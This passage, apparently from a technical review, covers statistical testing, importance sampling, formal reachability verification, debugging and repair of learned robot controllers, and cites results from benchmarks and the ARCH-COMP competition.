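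Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the pass criteria differ. One paper in the review required the hand to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. Abuelsamen proposes a common protocol that nobody has yet run in full. It uses about 100 physical trials per success rate, which gives an uncertainty of 10 percentage points either way. Comparing two controllers on three tasks, including tests with unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute per trial, not counting repairs and scoring.

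### What breaks the calculation

The formulas assume independent trials, and repeated trials with the same object are often anything but independent. If an arm can lift a particular mug once, it can probably do so ten times. With m trials per object and a correlation of ρ between results for the same object, n trials are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred trials using ten objects, with ρ at 0.5, are worth about 18. The upper bound after a clean result would then be roughly 15% instead of 3%. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects therefore matters more than the number of trials. Forty papers in the review state how many unfamiliar objects they used, and half of those used ten or fewer.

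A bound also applies only to the conditions the tester drew the trials from. If the tester leaves out dishes at the edge of the arm's reach because they are awkward to set up, no number of trials with other dishes will show how often the arm drops the ones at the edge.

During a long test, gripper pads wear down, motors heat up and people knock cameras. If one controller's trials all come before the other's, these changes count against the second. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, whose protocol Abuelsamen treats as the field's reference, recommend alternating the controllers within a session without letting the operator know which one is running. They also recommend writing the pass criterion beforehand and having someone else score the runs.

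Stopping when the results look good can make almost any controller pass. If a controller's true success rate is 88% and the tester restarts the count after every failure, perhaps blaming a bad setup, it will take about 330 trials on average to get 29 successes in a row. Anyone who sees only those 29 will conclude that the controller succeeds at least 90% of the time. A sequential test such as N-SCORE allows early stopping because it keeps every earlier result in the total, but it still requires independent trials under unchanging conditions.

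A recorded success can be false. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that 5 of 200 starting scenes in a simulated benchmark registered as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the controller had done anything meaningful. A controller that never moved would have scored 2.5%. The study excluded those scenes and checked the recording of every remaining success. Physical tests with automatic success detectors can have the same fault.

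### Importance sampling for rare failures

When failures are rare, most trials succeed and provide little information about how the controller fails. In importance sampling, the tester runs risky conditions more often than they occur in service, then weights the results to correct for this. If a condition has probability P in service and the tester selects it with probability q, each trial in that condition has a weight of P/q. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials divided by the total number of trials.

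In an invented example, 1% of the cups in a canteen are transparent, and the tester uses transparent cups in half of 1,000 trials. Each of these trials has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each trial with an ordinary cup has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The arm drops 100 of the 500 transparent cups and none of the ordinary ones, so the estimate is

(100 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.2%

Without importance sampling, 1,000 trials would have included about ten transparent cups and perhaps two failures. The standard error would have been about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.02 with importance sampling.

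That small standard error is misleading because zero failures in 500 trials with ordinary cups are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% for those cups, three times the overall estimate. If the robot had dropped just one ordinary cup, the estimate would have nearly doubled. The method gives a precise estimate only if the tester has correctly identified where the failures are.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that takes this into account. They draw a share α of the runs from conditions they believe to be risky and the rest from the conditions expected in service, which keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α). With probability 1 − β, the true failure rate is then at most

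Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where Z̄ is the weighted estimate, V the sample variance of the weighted results, and N the number of runs. The last term allows for a failure with a large weight that the runs happened to miss. Applied to the cups, with β at 5% and W at 1.98, the bound is about 2%, ten times the estimate. The exact bound after two failures in 1,000 ordinary trials is about 0.6%, so here the more sophisticated method actually gives the weaker guarantee. It improves faster with larger samples. In the team's simulated cruise-control test, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the ordinary bound.

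This many runs is realistic in simulation. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, on ground with bumps and hollows up to 10 centimetres high or deep. A run failed if the robot fell, hit its body or thigh hard, got stuck, or didn't reach the end in time. At each step, a small network trained on earlier runs rated 10,000 possible pieces of terrain by how likely they were to cause a failure. When the highest rating passed a threshold, the simulator usually chose terrain with probability proportional to its rating. Each run's weight was the product of the weights of its steps.

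From 119,990 guided runs, the team estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce about one failure every 2,800 runs, or about 43 in the same number of runs. The guided runs produced at least 681 failures, which is the number of matched runs in which the original controller failed and a retrained version succeeded.

If a tester gives some condition no chance of selection, the estimate omits every failure that condition would have caused, and the tester can't detect the omission from the results. He and colleagues kept 1% of the sampling uniform so that any terrain in their set could still be selected. But at a guided step, terrain that the network wrongly rated as harmless could come up 100 times less often than under ordinary sampling. Most test campaigns would then underestimate the failure rate, while an occasional one would contain a failure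 with a huge weight and overestimate it. The set contained only bumps and hollows, so the estimate doesn't cover ice or stairs.

The comparison with the improved controller has another weakness because the same network selected that controller's training terrain, decided when a specialist controller should take over from the original one, and guided the test. If the network overlooks a type of failure, training may not fix it and the test may rarely trigger it.

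He and colleagues also used importance sampling in 50 physical trials of an arm putting a banana on a plate. They estimated an 11.2% failure rate for the original controller, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. A common measure of how much uneven weights reduce the information in a sample is

N_eff = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²

and for these 50 trials it was 12.4. The interval came from repeatedly resampling the recorded trials, so it couldn't reflect failures in ordinary scenes that happened not to occur among the 50.

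### Certifying a controller as a black box

A buyer may receive a controller without its code, weights or training data, but can still run it and count failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an acceptance test. A run fails if the robot doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety budget, and the controller passes only if the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 5% or less. Counting both kinds of failure together prevents a controller from looking safe because it stops early, or capable because it exceeds the safety budget.

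The team trained 12 controllers, using four algorithms on each of three simulated robots, and ran each 10,000 times per setting. Two passed without added noise. The table shows four of the 12, all trained with the same basic algorithm, TRPO, with or without a penalty for safety violations.

| Robot | Safety penalty in training | Task failed | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Result |
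|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | No | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Rejected |
| Ant | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Passed |
| Car | Yes | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Rejected |
| Point robot | Yes | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Passed |

The car's controller failed in fewer than 5% of runs, but the upper bound on its failure rate was still above the limit. This was partly because the team tested nine combinations of sensor and motor noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine bounds together. They used a Bonferroni correction, dividing the allowed 10% chance of error by nine. With the full 10% for this one setting, the bound would have been 4.9% and the controller would have passed. The correction is appropriate for a claim about all nine settings, but a buyer interested in only one should say so before the test.

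The point robot's controller still passed at the highest tested level of motor noise, but it failed 68% of its runs when the sensors were noisy too. A second certificate, for average reward, was too loose to be useful in practice. It assumed only that rewards lie within a fixed range, and that range was so wide that a controller averaging 21.7 received a guaranteed minimum average of −278.

GS and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real deployment. Their large samples came from simulation, but checking a controller against a 5% failure limit doesn't necessarily require that many trials. In a single setting, 45 physical trials without a failure would be enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Large samples mainly help when a controller's failure rate is close to the limit, as the car controller's is.

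### Continuous runs and human interventions

In most physical tests, someone puts everything back in place after each trial. A robot at work has to start each job from wherever the last one ended, with objects out of position and bins emptying. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by Tommoro Robotics about its own VLA, therefore tests controllers in continuous one-hour runs. It reports tasks completed per hour and the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of times the robot needed outside help.

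In the physical test, a humanoid robot took one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box passing on a conveyor belt. The operator recorded an intervention when the robot ran out of time or someone had to stop it, then reset the robot for the next attempt. The bins started full, with more than 100 objects in random piles. Staff reshuffled the objects only after five interventions in a row, and refilled the bins only when they were less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row.

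| Controller | Training data | Tasks per hour | Seconds between interventions | Interventions per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46.1 | 78 | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and continuous work | 79 | 94.6 | 38 | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 53.7 | 67 | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and continuous work | 63 | 78.2 | 46 | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and continuous work, sped up | 124 | 137.4 | 26 | 82.7% |

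The paper's main comparison is between Habilis-β and the version of π0.5 with standard training, and much of the gap between them comes from the training data. The standard data consisted of separate demonstrations that each ended in success. π0.5 completed four times as many tasks when trained on other data, which included unstructured play with objects and demonstrations in which a person repeated the job many times without a reset. This fits the paper's argument that controllers need practice with the untidy situations that build up during continuous work, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the continuous demonstrations from that of the play data.

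One hour is also a short test. If interventions occur independently, chance could explain the difference between 26 and 38 interventions, but not the difference between 26 and 78. Interventions may well come in clusters, for example when the remaining objects lie awkwardly, which would increase the uncertainty. Although a success rate of 82.7% doesn't make it obvious, even the best controller needed help every 2.3 minutes on average, so it could not have worked unattended.

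Tommoro trained one version of Habilis-β on demonstrations with the free movements sped up and another on the originals. In simulation, their success rates were similar, at 78.5% and 76.8%. The faster version completed 573 tasks per hour, compared with 251 for the slower one, but the time between interventions was 39.2 seconds rather than 72.4. It needed help almost twice as often per hour, though less often per completed task. A factory that has to pay someone to stand by the robot might prefer the slower version.

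The mean time between interventions also depends on the time limits. In simulation, the limits were 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 for the third, so a controller that never moved would average 20 seconds between interventions. GR00T N1.5 with standard training averaged 20.4 seconds and completed about one task an hour. The simulated test also supplied new objects after every success, so less disorder built up than in the physical test.

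A bound similar to the one for clean trials applies to continuous runs. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, a run of T hours has none with probability e^(−λT). Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/T. To show that a robot needs help less than once per eight-hour shift on average, a tester would have to run it for 24 hours without an intervention.

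## Formal verification of a controller and its environment

Formal verification uses a mathematical model of the controller and its environment and aims to prove that no run can violate a requirement, whereas simulations and physical trials check only the runs that are carried out. Much of the recent work on learned controllers uses reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the closed loop can enter and then checks whether that set includes any unsafe states.

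### Following a set of states

Suppose a small robot drives straight towards a wall. Once a second, its controller sets the speed, in metres per second, to half the distance in metres. The robot starts between 2 and 3 metres from the wall, and a distance of zero or less is unsafe. Each round of the analysis has four steps:

1. Pass the current set through the controller. Distances of 2 to 3 metres give speeds of 1 to 1.5 metres per second.
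2. Pass the distances and speeds through the dynamics. The new distance is the old one minus one second of travel.
3. Enclose the result in a simple shape, here an interval. Its lower end is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 metres and its upper end is 3 − 1 = 2 metres.
4. Check for overlap with the unsafe set, both at the end of the second and during it. If there is none, start the next round from the new interval.

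| Round | True range of distances (m) | Computed interval (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.5 to 1.75 |

The second round ends in an overlap, although this robot can never touch the wall because its distance halves every second. The overlap appears because the calculation combined the shortest distance with the highest speed, which the robot only reaches when it is further away. Each round widens the computed interval by 50%, while the true range shrinks by half.

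Splitting the start into four intervals of 25 centimetres and following each one separately removes the overlap in round 2, but another appears in round 3. Keeping the relation between speed and distance works better. If the analysis stores the speed as "half the distance" instead of "between 1 and 1.5", the new distance is exactly half the old one and the excess disappears. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how early tools enclosed a network's outputs in boxes and accumulated large errors. Later tools approximate the network by a polynomial with a bound on the error, which preserves much of the relation.

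An analysis is sound if its enclosures never leave out a state that the modelled system can enter. If F stands for one round of controller and dynamics, and Xₖ for the enclosure after k rounds, this means

F(Xₖ) ⊆ Xₖ₊₁

If none of the enclosures up to round T touches the unsafe set, including the enclosures of the states between decisions, then every run in the model is safe for T rounds, even runs nobody would have thought to test. If Xₖ₊₁ also lies inside Xₖ, no new states can appear later and the proof holds for unlimited time. An overlap with the unsafe set does not prove that any run is unsafe, because it may consist only of states that the enclosures added, as it did for the robot and the wall.

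### Why no tool can always answer

Better enclosures reduce the number of inconclusive results, but no tool can eliminate them for every system. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a neural-network control system reaches a given set of states. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, and jump to another line of its program when a counter is zero. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers carries out one instruction of the program. Its inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and the plant feeds its outputs back as the next inputs. This system reaches its target state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

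The result depends on unlimited time and on counters that can grow without limit. An exact calculation is possible for networks of this type over a fixed number of steps if the plant is simple enough. But even the corresponding question about a single pass through the network is NP-complete, and known exact methods can take impractically long on large networks. So in practice, verification tools use enclosures and sometimes return "unknown".

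### A thousand clean runs and a failed proof

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) compared sampling with verification on Car2D, a simulated car that has to get past two rectangular obstacles. Once a second, the controller uses the car's position, heading and speed to choose an acceleration and a turn rate. The car starts anywhere in a one-metre square, at 0.94 to 0.98 metres per second, with its heading within a range of about 6°. The team ran the trained controller from 1,000 sampled starting states and saw no unsafe behaviour. But reachability analysis found that the reachable set it computed overlapped the unsafe set at the third step, about when a car at that speed draws level with the first obstacle.

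The car may really crash from a few starting states that the sample missed. Under the bound for trials without failures, 1,000 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

The analysis may also have been too cautious because it can overestimate the range of states the car can reach. The controller's output is constant within each of 40,000 grid cells, so the analysis uses the exact output, and any overestimate comes from how it calculates the car's motion. After every step, the software encloses position, heading and speed in a box, which discards the relations between them. It also allows the car to move in any direction at its top speed during each short interval between decisions. With ten intervals a second, this adds roughly 10 centimetres on every side, so the software repeats the check with 100 intervals before it accepts a violation. It merges nearby boxes to save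 time, and recalculates without merging when it finds a violation. These checks remove some of the overestimate, but not the part caused by using boxes, and Kresse and colleagues call their calculations relatively coarse.

The failed proof guided repairs to the controller until it passed, but this doesn't show whether the original controller could crash. The sampled runs rarely entered some of the regions where the repair changed the controller's output, which is consistent with either possibility.

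A single crash in the model would show that the overlap is real. To find one, a tester could trace the overlapping box back to the starting states it came from and concentrate a falsification search there. If those states make up a thousandth of the starting set, the original sample contained only about one of them. To show that the overlap is spurious, the tester would have to split that region into smaller boxes, or use shapes that preserve more of the relations, until the overlap disappears. If both attempts fail, it remains unknown whether the controller can crash in the model, so its safety is unproven.

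### The 2026 verification competition

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition mentioned earlier for its falsification tools, also has a category for proofs about neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove the requirement in some of these benchmarks.

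| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 227 s, smaller starting set | Unknown | No result |
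| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The quadrotor results show how another tool can resolve a case like Car2D. JuliaReach could not prove that the controller was correct, although simulations looked fine. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved it, so JuliaReach's enclosures must have been too loose. In an airplane benchmark, by contrast, JuliaReach started a run from the highest allowed value of every variable, and the airplane violated its requirement within seven controller decisions. Because ordinary simulation has numerical errors, JuliaReach also enclosed that run in a validated set.

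The problems are small, with networks of at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the verdicts hardly changed, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

Spacecraft docking is still unsolved. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches the dock, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also leaves very little margin. In its worst corner, the spacecraft is about 99 metres away and moving at 0.396 metres per second, against a limit of 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof with the range of starting velocities halved.

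The pole on a cart has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the overestimate of the reachable states builds up over 500 decisions. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Splitting the starting set into pieces helps, but the number of pieces multiplies with every variable, and CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 for the quadrotor.

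Developers can also make a controller easier to verify. CORA verified one of the two navigation networks about 180 times faster than the other, which is the same size, because the developers had trained it on sets of states instead of single points. Kresse and colleagues went further with their grid-based controllers. They certified three of them for spacecraft docking, two after small repairs. The certification covers a larger starting region than the competition's and the whole approach to the dock, which took more than 850 steps. This doesn't solve the competition's benchmark, whose controller is a different network.

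### Cameras and large models

All these controllers receive only a few numbers, such as positions and speeds. But even a camera image of 100 by 100 colour pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and no simple equation gives the image for each position of the robot. A box containing all the images a car might see from the middle of its lane would consist mostly of visual noise that no camera would produce. The network could respond to that noise in any way, so the enclosure of its steering commands would be useless.

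Researchers therefore put a simpler model of the camera into the loop. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), geometric models work well for runway landing and lane keeping, where a few lines determine most of the image, but work poorly in unstructured places. Researchers can instead train a network to generate the images. Such networks usually have extra inputs that make their images more varied, but a proof needs as small a set of realistic images as possible.

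VLAs are harder to verify because they typically have billions of weights, and many verification tools accept only fairly small networks of simple design. Many VLAs also depend on transformers and diffusion models, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as often opaque to current tools, though early work on them exists. Verifying a VLA in a kitchen would also require an accurate model of everything it touches. For now, according to *LEAP* (2026), an invalid action by such a controller is discovered only when the robot carries it out and fails.

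Other kinds of proof have different limits. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force a violation. The traditional method calculates a value at every point of a grid, so with 100 points per variable, four variables need 100 million values and the quadrotor's 12 would need 10²⁴. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never rises through zero during a run. It scales better because checking it involves single steps instead of whole runs, but it suits only simple requirements such as staying out of a region. Developers often train a network as the certificate and must then prove that the network has these properties everywhere.

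Zheng and colleagues propose breaking the problem up with symbolic abstractions, which describe a scene through objects, positions and relations instead of pixels. For example, a delivery robot's vision network might report the distance to the nearest person. An engineer could prove that the motion controller never makes the robot hit anyone, provided that the reported distance is within 10 centimetres of the truth and that people walk no faster than 2 metres per second. This proof involves only a few variables. The engineer can use recorded images to study separately whether the vision network stays within 10 centimetres. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof for each component can assume what other components guarantee.

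The vision network is the weak point because its guarantee will usually be statistical. If its error stays within 10 centimetres on 99.9% of images, a robot that processes 20 images a second will violate the proof's assumptions every 50 seconds on average. Most of those moments may be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### What a proof assumes

Car2D's verification and its 1,000 simulated runs used the same equations of motion, so an error in those equations would affect both. Kresse and colleagues proved their repaired controllers safe for unlimited time in a cruise-control benchmark where the car ahead keeps a constant speed and the following car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, roughly ten times what an ordinary road car can do. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), so a car closing at 20 metres per second needs 2 metres in the benchmark. At a more realistic 8 metres per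 second squared, it would need 25 metres and crash from many of the starting states that the proof covers. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a real car, though the benchmark is useful for comparing methods.

An engineer can allow for an imperfect model by adding a bounded disturbance, but this makes the enclosures larger. One ARCH-COMP benchmark adds an unknown acceleration of up to 0.0001 to a simple car. If the benchmark uses metres and seconds, a one-degree slope in the floor would produce an acceleration about 1,700 times that limit.

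A model also includes assumptions about how other road users, or a pilot, will behave. In an aircraft benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations. For one initial climb rate, the verification tools CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

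The competition's proofs also assume that the controller receives the exact state of the plant. A real robot has to estimate its state from sensors, with errors like those that Shi and colleagues measured in a walking robot's orientation. A proof can cover such errors if the analysis widens each set of possible states by a bound on the error before passing it to the controller, but the deployed robot's errors must stay within that bound. Delays in the controller's reaction can also affect whether it meets its requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, treats every controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and under this assumption a single-pendulum controller that the other three tools had proved correct violated its requirement.

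A proof applies only to the exact network and starting states that were verified. One of the docking controllers passed verification without repair but failed in 4.4% of 1,000 later runs. Those runs started 130 metres from the dock, on a circle that lies partly outside the region covered by the proof. Retraining the network invalidates both the proof and earlier test results.

Finally, the written requirement may leave out something that matters. In Car2D, a run counts as complete once the car has safely reached the goal line at 6 metres, and the analysis ignores what happens next. The second obstacle extends to 6.1 metres, so a car could cross the line just beside the obstacle, turn into its last 10 centimetres and crash without contradicting the proof.

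## Diagnosing and repairing a faulty controller

Suppose a tester reports that a rover left its marked track near the end of a long simulated drive. The developer has to reproduce the failure, shorten the drive to the part that triggers it, find out why the rover steered badly, change the controller, and check that the change broke nothing else. Developers of ordinary software have mature tools for each step. With a learned controller, the same drive may end differently each time, no single line of code is at fault, and a change to the network can alter its behaviour in any situation.

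### Reproducing and shrinking the failure

The rover may well stay on the track when the developer repeats the drive. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) traces such differences to the simulator's physics engine, the time the network takes to process each image, and delays in the messages between software components. VLAs often add more randomness. The paper cites simulated driving tests, of which 4% to 68%, depending on the setup, varied noticeably between repeats.

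Delta debugging is an established way to shrink a failing test. It removes part of the input, runs the rest, and keeps the smaller version if the failure still occurs. Suppose a rover leaves the track at the 17th of 20 recorded waypoints. The algorithm discards the last three waypoints and starts a new run at waypoint 9, with the position and heading recorded there. The rover fails again, and it also fails when started from waypoint 13. It stays on the track when started from waypoint 15 but fails from waypoint 14, so the developer has to study only waypoints 14 to 17 instead of all 20.

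This procedure assumes that one run settles each question. If the rover fails only half the time from waypoint 13, one lucky run would make the algorithm keep the earlier waypoints for no reason. Valle's team therefore runs the original test 30 times and groups the failures by measured characteristics, such as where the rover left the track. The largest group becomes the target. Each shortened test also gets 30 runs. If the target failure occurs in a of the original runs and b of the shortened ones, the algorithm requires

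(a / (30 − a)) / (b / (30 − b)) ≤ 1.68

With 18 failures in the original runs, 15 in the shortened ones are enough (a ratio of 1.5), but 14 are not (1.71). A statistical test must also find no significant difference between the characteristics of the two sets of failures. This condition is weak when few runs fail, because the test then has too little data to detect a difference.

Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so a faster version runs each candidate once and provisionally accepts it if the failure looks like the target. It does the full 30 runs only on candidates that pass and on the final result, and returns to an earlier candidate if the failure has been lost.

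With 30 repeats, the method shortened the failing drives on three simulated circuits by 60% to 84% on average, and the shortened tests reproduced the target failure in 93% to 100% of runs. On three long tasks for a VLA, every reduction reached the smallest permitted size, about 50 of 720 actions. On one circuit, using 10 repeats instead of 30 cut the average debugging time from 3.3 to 2.0 hours, but the resulting tests reproduced the failure only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

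The shortened tests reproduced their failures more often than the originals did. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run gives random variation more time to push the robot away from the conditions that cause the failure. The method also biases the result in this direction, because it rejects candidates that fail much less often than the original but accepts any that fail more often. And a run that starts at waypoint 14 skips the earlier part of the drive, where the rover might have taken a slightly different path. The shortened test is therefore better for debugging, but its failure rate overestimates how often the rover would fail on a full drive.

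Shortening a failing test does not identify the cause of the failure. Ten reductions of the same failing drive left ten different numbers of waypoints, so the exact point where a shortened test starts has no special meaning.

### Sorting failures by stage

A developer who has recorded many failures can first look for the stage of the task where they begin. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, tested a mobile robot on 20 simulated household tasks of 2 to 15 subtasks each. A language model planned the subtasks and a VLA carried them out. The VLA succeeded on 80% of single subtasks, but the robot completed only 19 of 100 full tasks. Compounding explains part of this gap, since a robot with an 80% chance of success on each subtask would complete seven in a row only 21% of the time.

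For each of the 81 failed runs, the team looked for the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. A missed grasp didn't count if the robot completed that subtask within its next three replanning attempts.

| Stage of the first unrecovered error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, e.g., the wrong object or the wrong order | 17 | 21.0% |
| Navigation and positioning of the base | 21 | 25.9% |
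| Manipulation | 43 | 53.1% |

Three reviewers all agreed on the stage in 26 of 30 randomly chosen failures. The scheme has no category for perception. If the robot misjudges where a cup is and closes its gripper on air, the run counts as a manipulation failure, although better grasping skills wouldn't help. To decide whether to retrain the vision part of the system, a developer has to look more closely at each run.

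Wang's team then added software for each stage and left the VLA's weights unchanged. The planner received task summaries made from demonstration videos and a searchable memory of earlier images. Another tool checked whether the target was within reach and moved the base if necessary, and a final tool corrected the hand's position. Success rose from 19% to 47%. The base adjustment produced the largest single gain, from 29% to 40%. Failures from poor base positioning fell from 11 to 1, and those from misaligned or empty grasps fell from 10 to 3.

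Many of the remaining failures happened later in the task, when the robot dropped an object on the way or put it in the wrong place. The original table counts only one error per run, so a run listed as a planning failure might still have failed at the grasp if the plan had been correct. Removing all 17 planning errors would probably have added fewer than 17 successes, and developers need to sort the failures again after each fix.

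### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

If the controller learned by imitation, the fault may lie in its training data. The most direct way to find a harmful demonstration is to remove one, retrain, and measure the success rate again, but 150 demonstrations would require 150 retrainings. Agia describes a method called CUPID that estimates the effects with influence functions instead. The influence of demonstration z on performance is

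I(z) = −∇J(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ(z) is the training error on the demonstration, and J is the average score of the robot's runs, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) estimates how the weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training, and ∇J(θ) gives the effect of that shift on performance.

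Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because J depends on how the physical world responds to the robot. CUPID therefore uses recorded runs. For each action in a run, it estimates how much each demonstration made that action more likely. It then adds up each demonstration's estimates over the run and multiplies the sum by +1 if the run succeeded or −1 if it failed. The average over all runs is the demonstration's score. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed runs more likely get low scores, and the developer removes the lowest-scoring ones and retrains.

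One experiment with a physical arm shows why this can work better than looking for patterns in the failures. The arm had to pull a book off a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. Most of the demonstrations with a white background happened to show horizontal pulls. In tests with a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and the top book fell. A competing method that compared the scenes in failed and successful runs attributed the failures to the stacked book. CUPID identified the horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and retraining on the data it selected raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. Each rate comes from only 25 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

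In another experiment, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it. The testers then redistributed the weight in the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original controller always slid the bin, so it failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations without needing any successful runs, and the retrained controllers succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. Two methods that favoured consistent demonstrations rated lifting as poor quality because it varied more, and their controllers kept sliding the bin.

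Removing demonstrations can't teach the robot a skill that none of them show. If nobody had demonstrated lifting, the developer would have had to record new data. The estimates also assume that the effect of removing several demonstrations is the sum of the effects of removing each one, which is doubtful when a developer removes half the data or more. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the controller worse.

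### Ways to change the controller

Retraining a controller on its failures requires the right action for each failing situation. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents an early framework for industrial systems that finds these actions by search, and tests it on six such systems. Suppose a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. The software finds the period when the car was too close and searches for a replacement sequence of acceleration and braking commands. The replacement can begin at any time before the violation, because the car probably braked too late. The search tries to maximise the margin above 5 metres while staying close to the original commands.

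The simulator then runs the controller, switches to the replacement commands, and switches back. If another violation follows, the process repeats until the whole run is safe. The corrected run then goes into the training data. The corrected commands satisfy the requirement in that run, but the retrained network may not reproduce them. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that plain retraining sometimes produces a less robust controller.

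Other methods change the weights directly. Kresse and colleagues point out that much of this work constrains a network's output for particular inputs without considering how the robot will then move. To make the whole system meet a requirement, a search has to pick suspect weights, try new values, and simulate the closed loop each time. The search doesn't need to be given the correct actions, but each attempt must simulate both the runs that failed and those that previously succeeded, because the same weights affect many situations.

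Causal repair looks for the controller outputs that caused the violation and ignores the weights. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible inputs and outputs into small cells and makes a table of the controller's responses. Roughly, a group of table entries is the cause if changing them would have prevented the violation and no smaller group would have been enough. Those changes also serve as the repair. If the search finds no such group, the developer can conclude, with a stated level of confidence, that the controller's outputs did not cause the violation, and can look elsewhere, for example at the sensors.

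Lu and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They assume an exact simulator with no randomness and a single starting state, so their guarantee covers only the run that failed. A car starting slightly further down the hill could still violate the requirement after the repair.

### A repair guided by a failed proof

ReachECO repairs all runs that start in a given region of states. Kresse's team used it on Car2D, the simulated car that has to get past two obstacles. ReachECO requires a controller that divides the possible states into a grid and has one fixed action for each cell. The team used differentiable weightless controllers, which consist mainly of small lookup tables of ones and zeros but learn by gradient descent like ordinary networks.

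1. The forward check is a reachability analysis that uses boxes, each within one grid cell. A box fails if its action could lead to an unsafe state during the step or to a losing state at the end of it. A losing state is one from which no available action can prevent a later violation. At first, the algorithm may know of no losing states except the unsafe ones.
2. The backward search tries other actions for each failing box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action after which the robot can stay safe for two steps, then back another step and looks for three, and so on. Every state to which the first action could lead must have a safe second action. If every action from a region leads to losing states, the algorithm records that region as losing too, so that it doesn't have to search it again.
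3. A solver combines the repairs. Each successful search produces a list of safe options, but two failures may need different actions in the same cell. The solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the lists, and prefers actions close to the original ones. If it finds no such combination, the algorithm looks for an earlier action that would prevent one of the conflicting failures. If the conflicting repairs already begin at the first step, it stops and returns "unknown".
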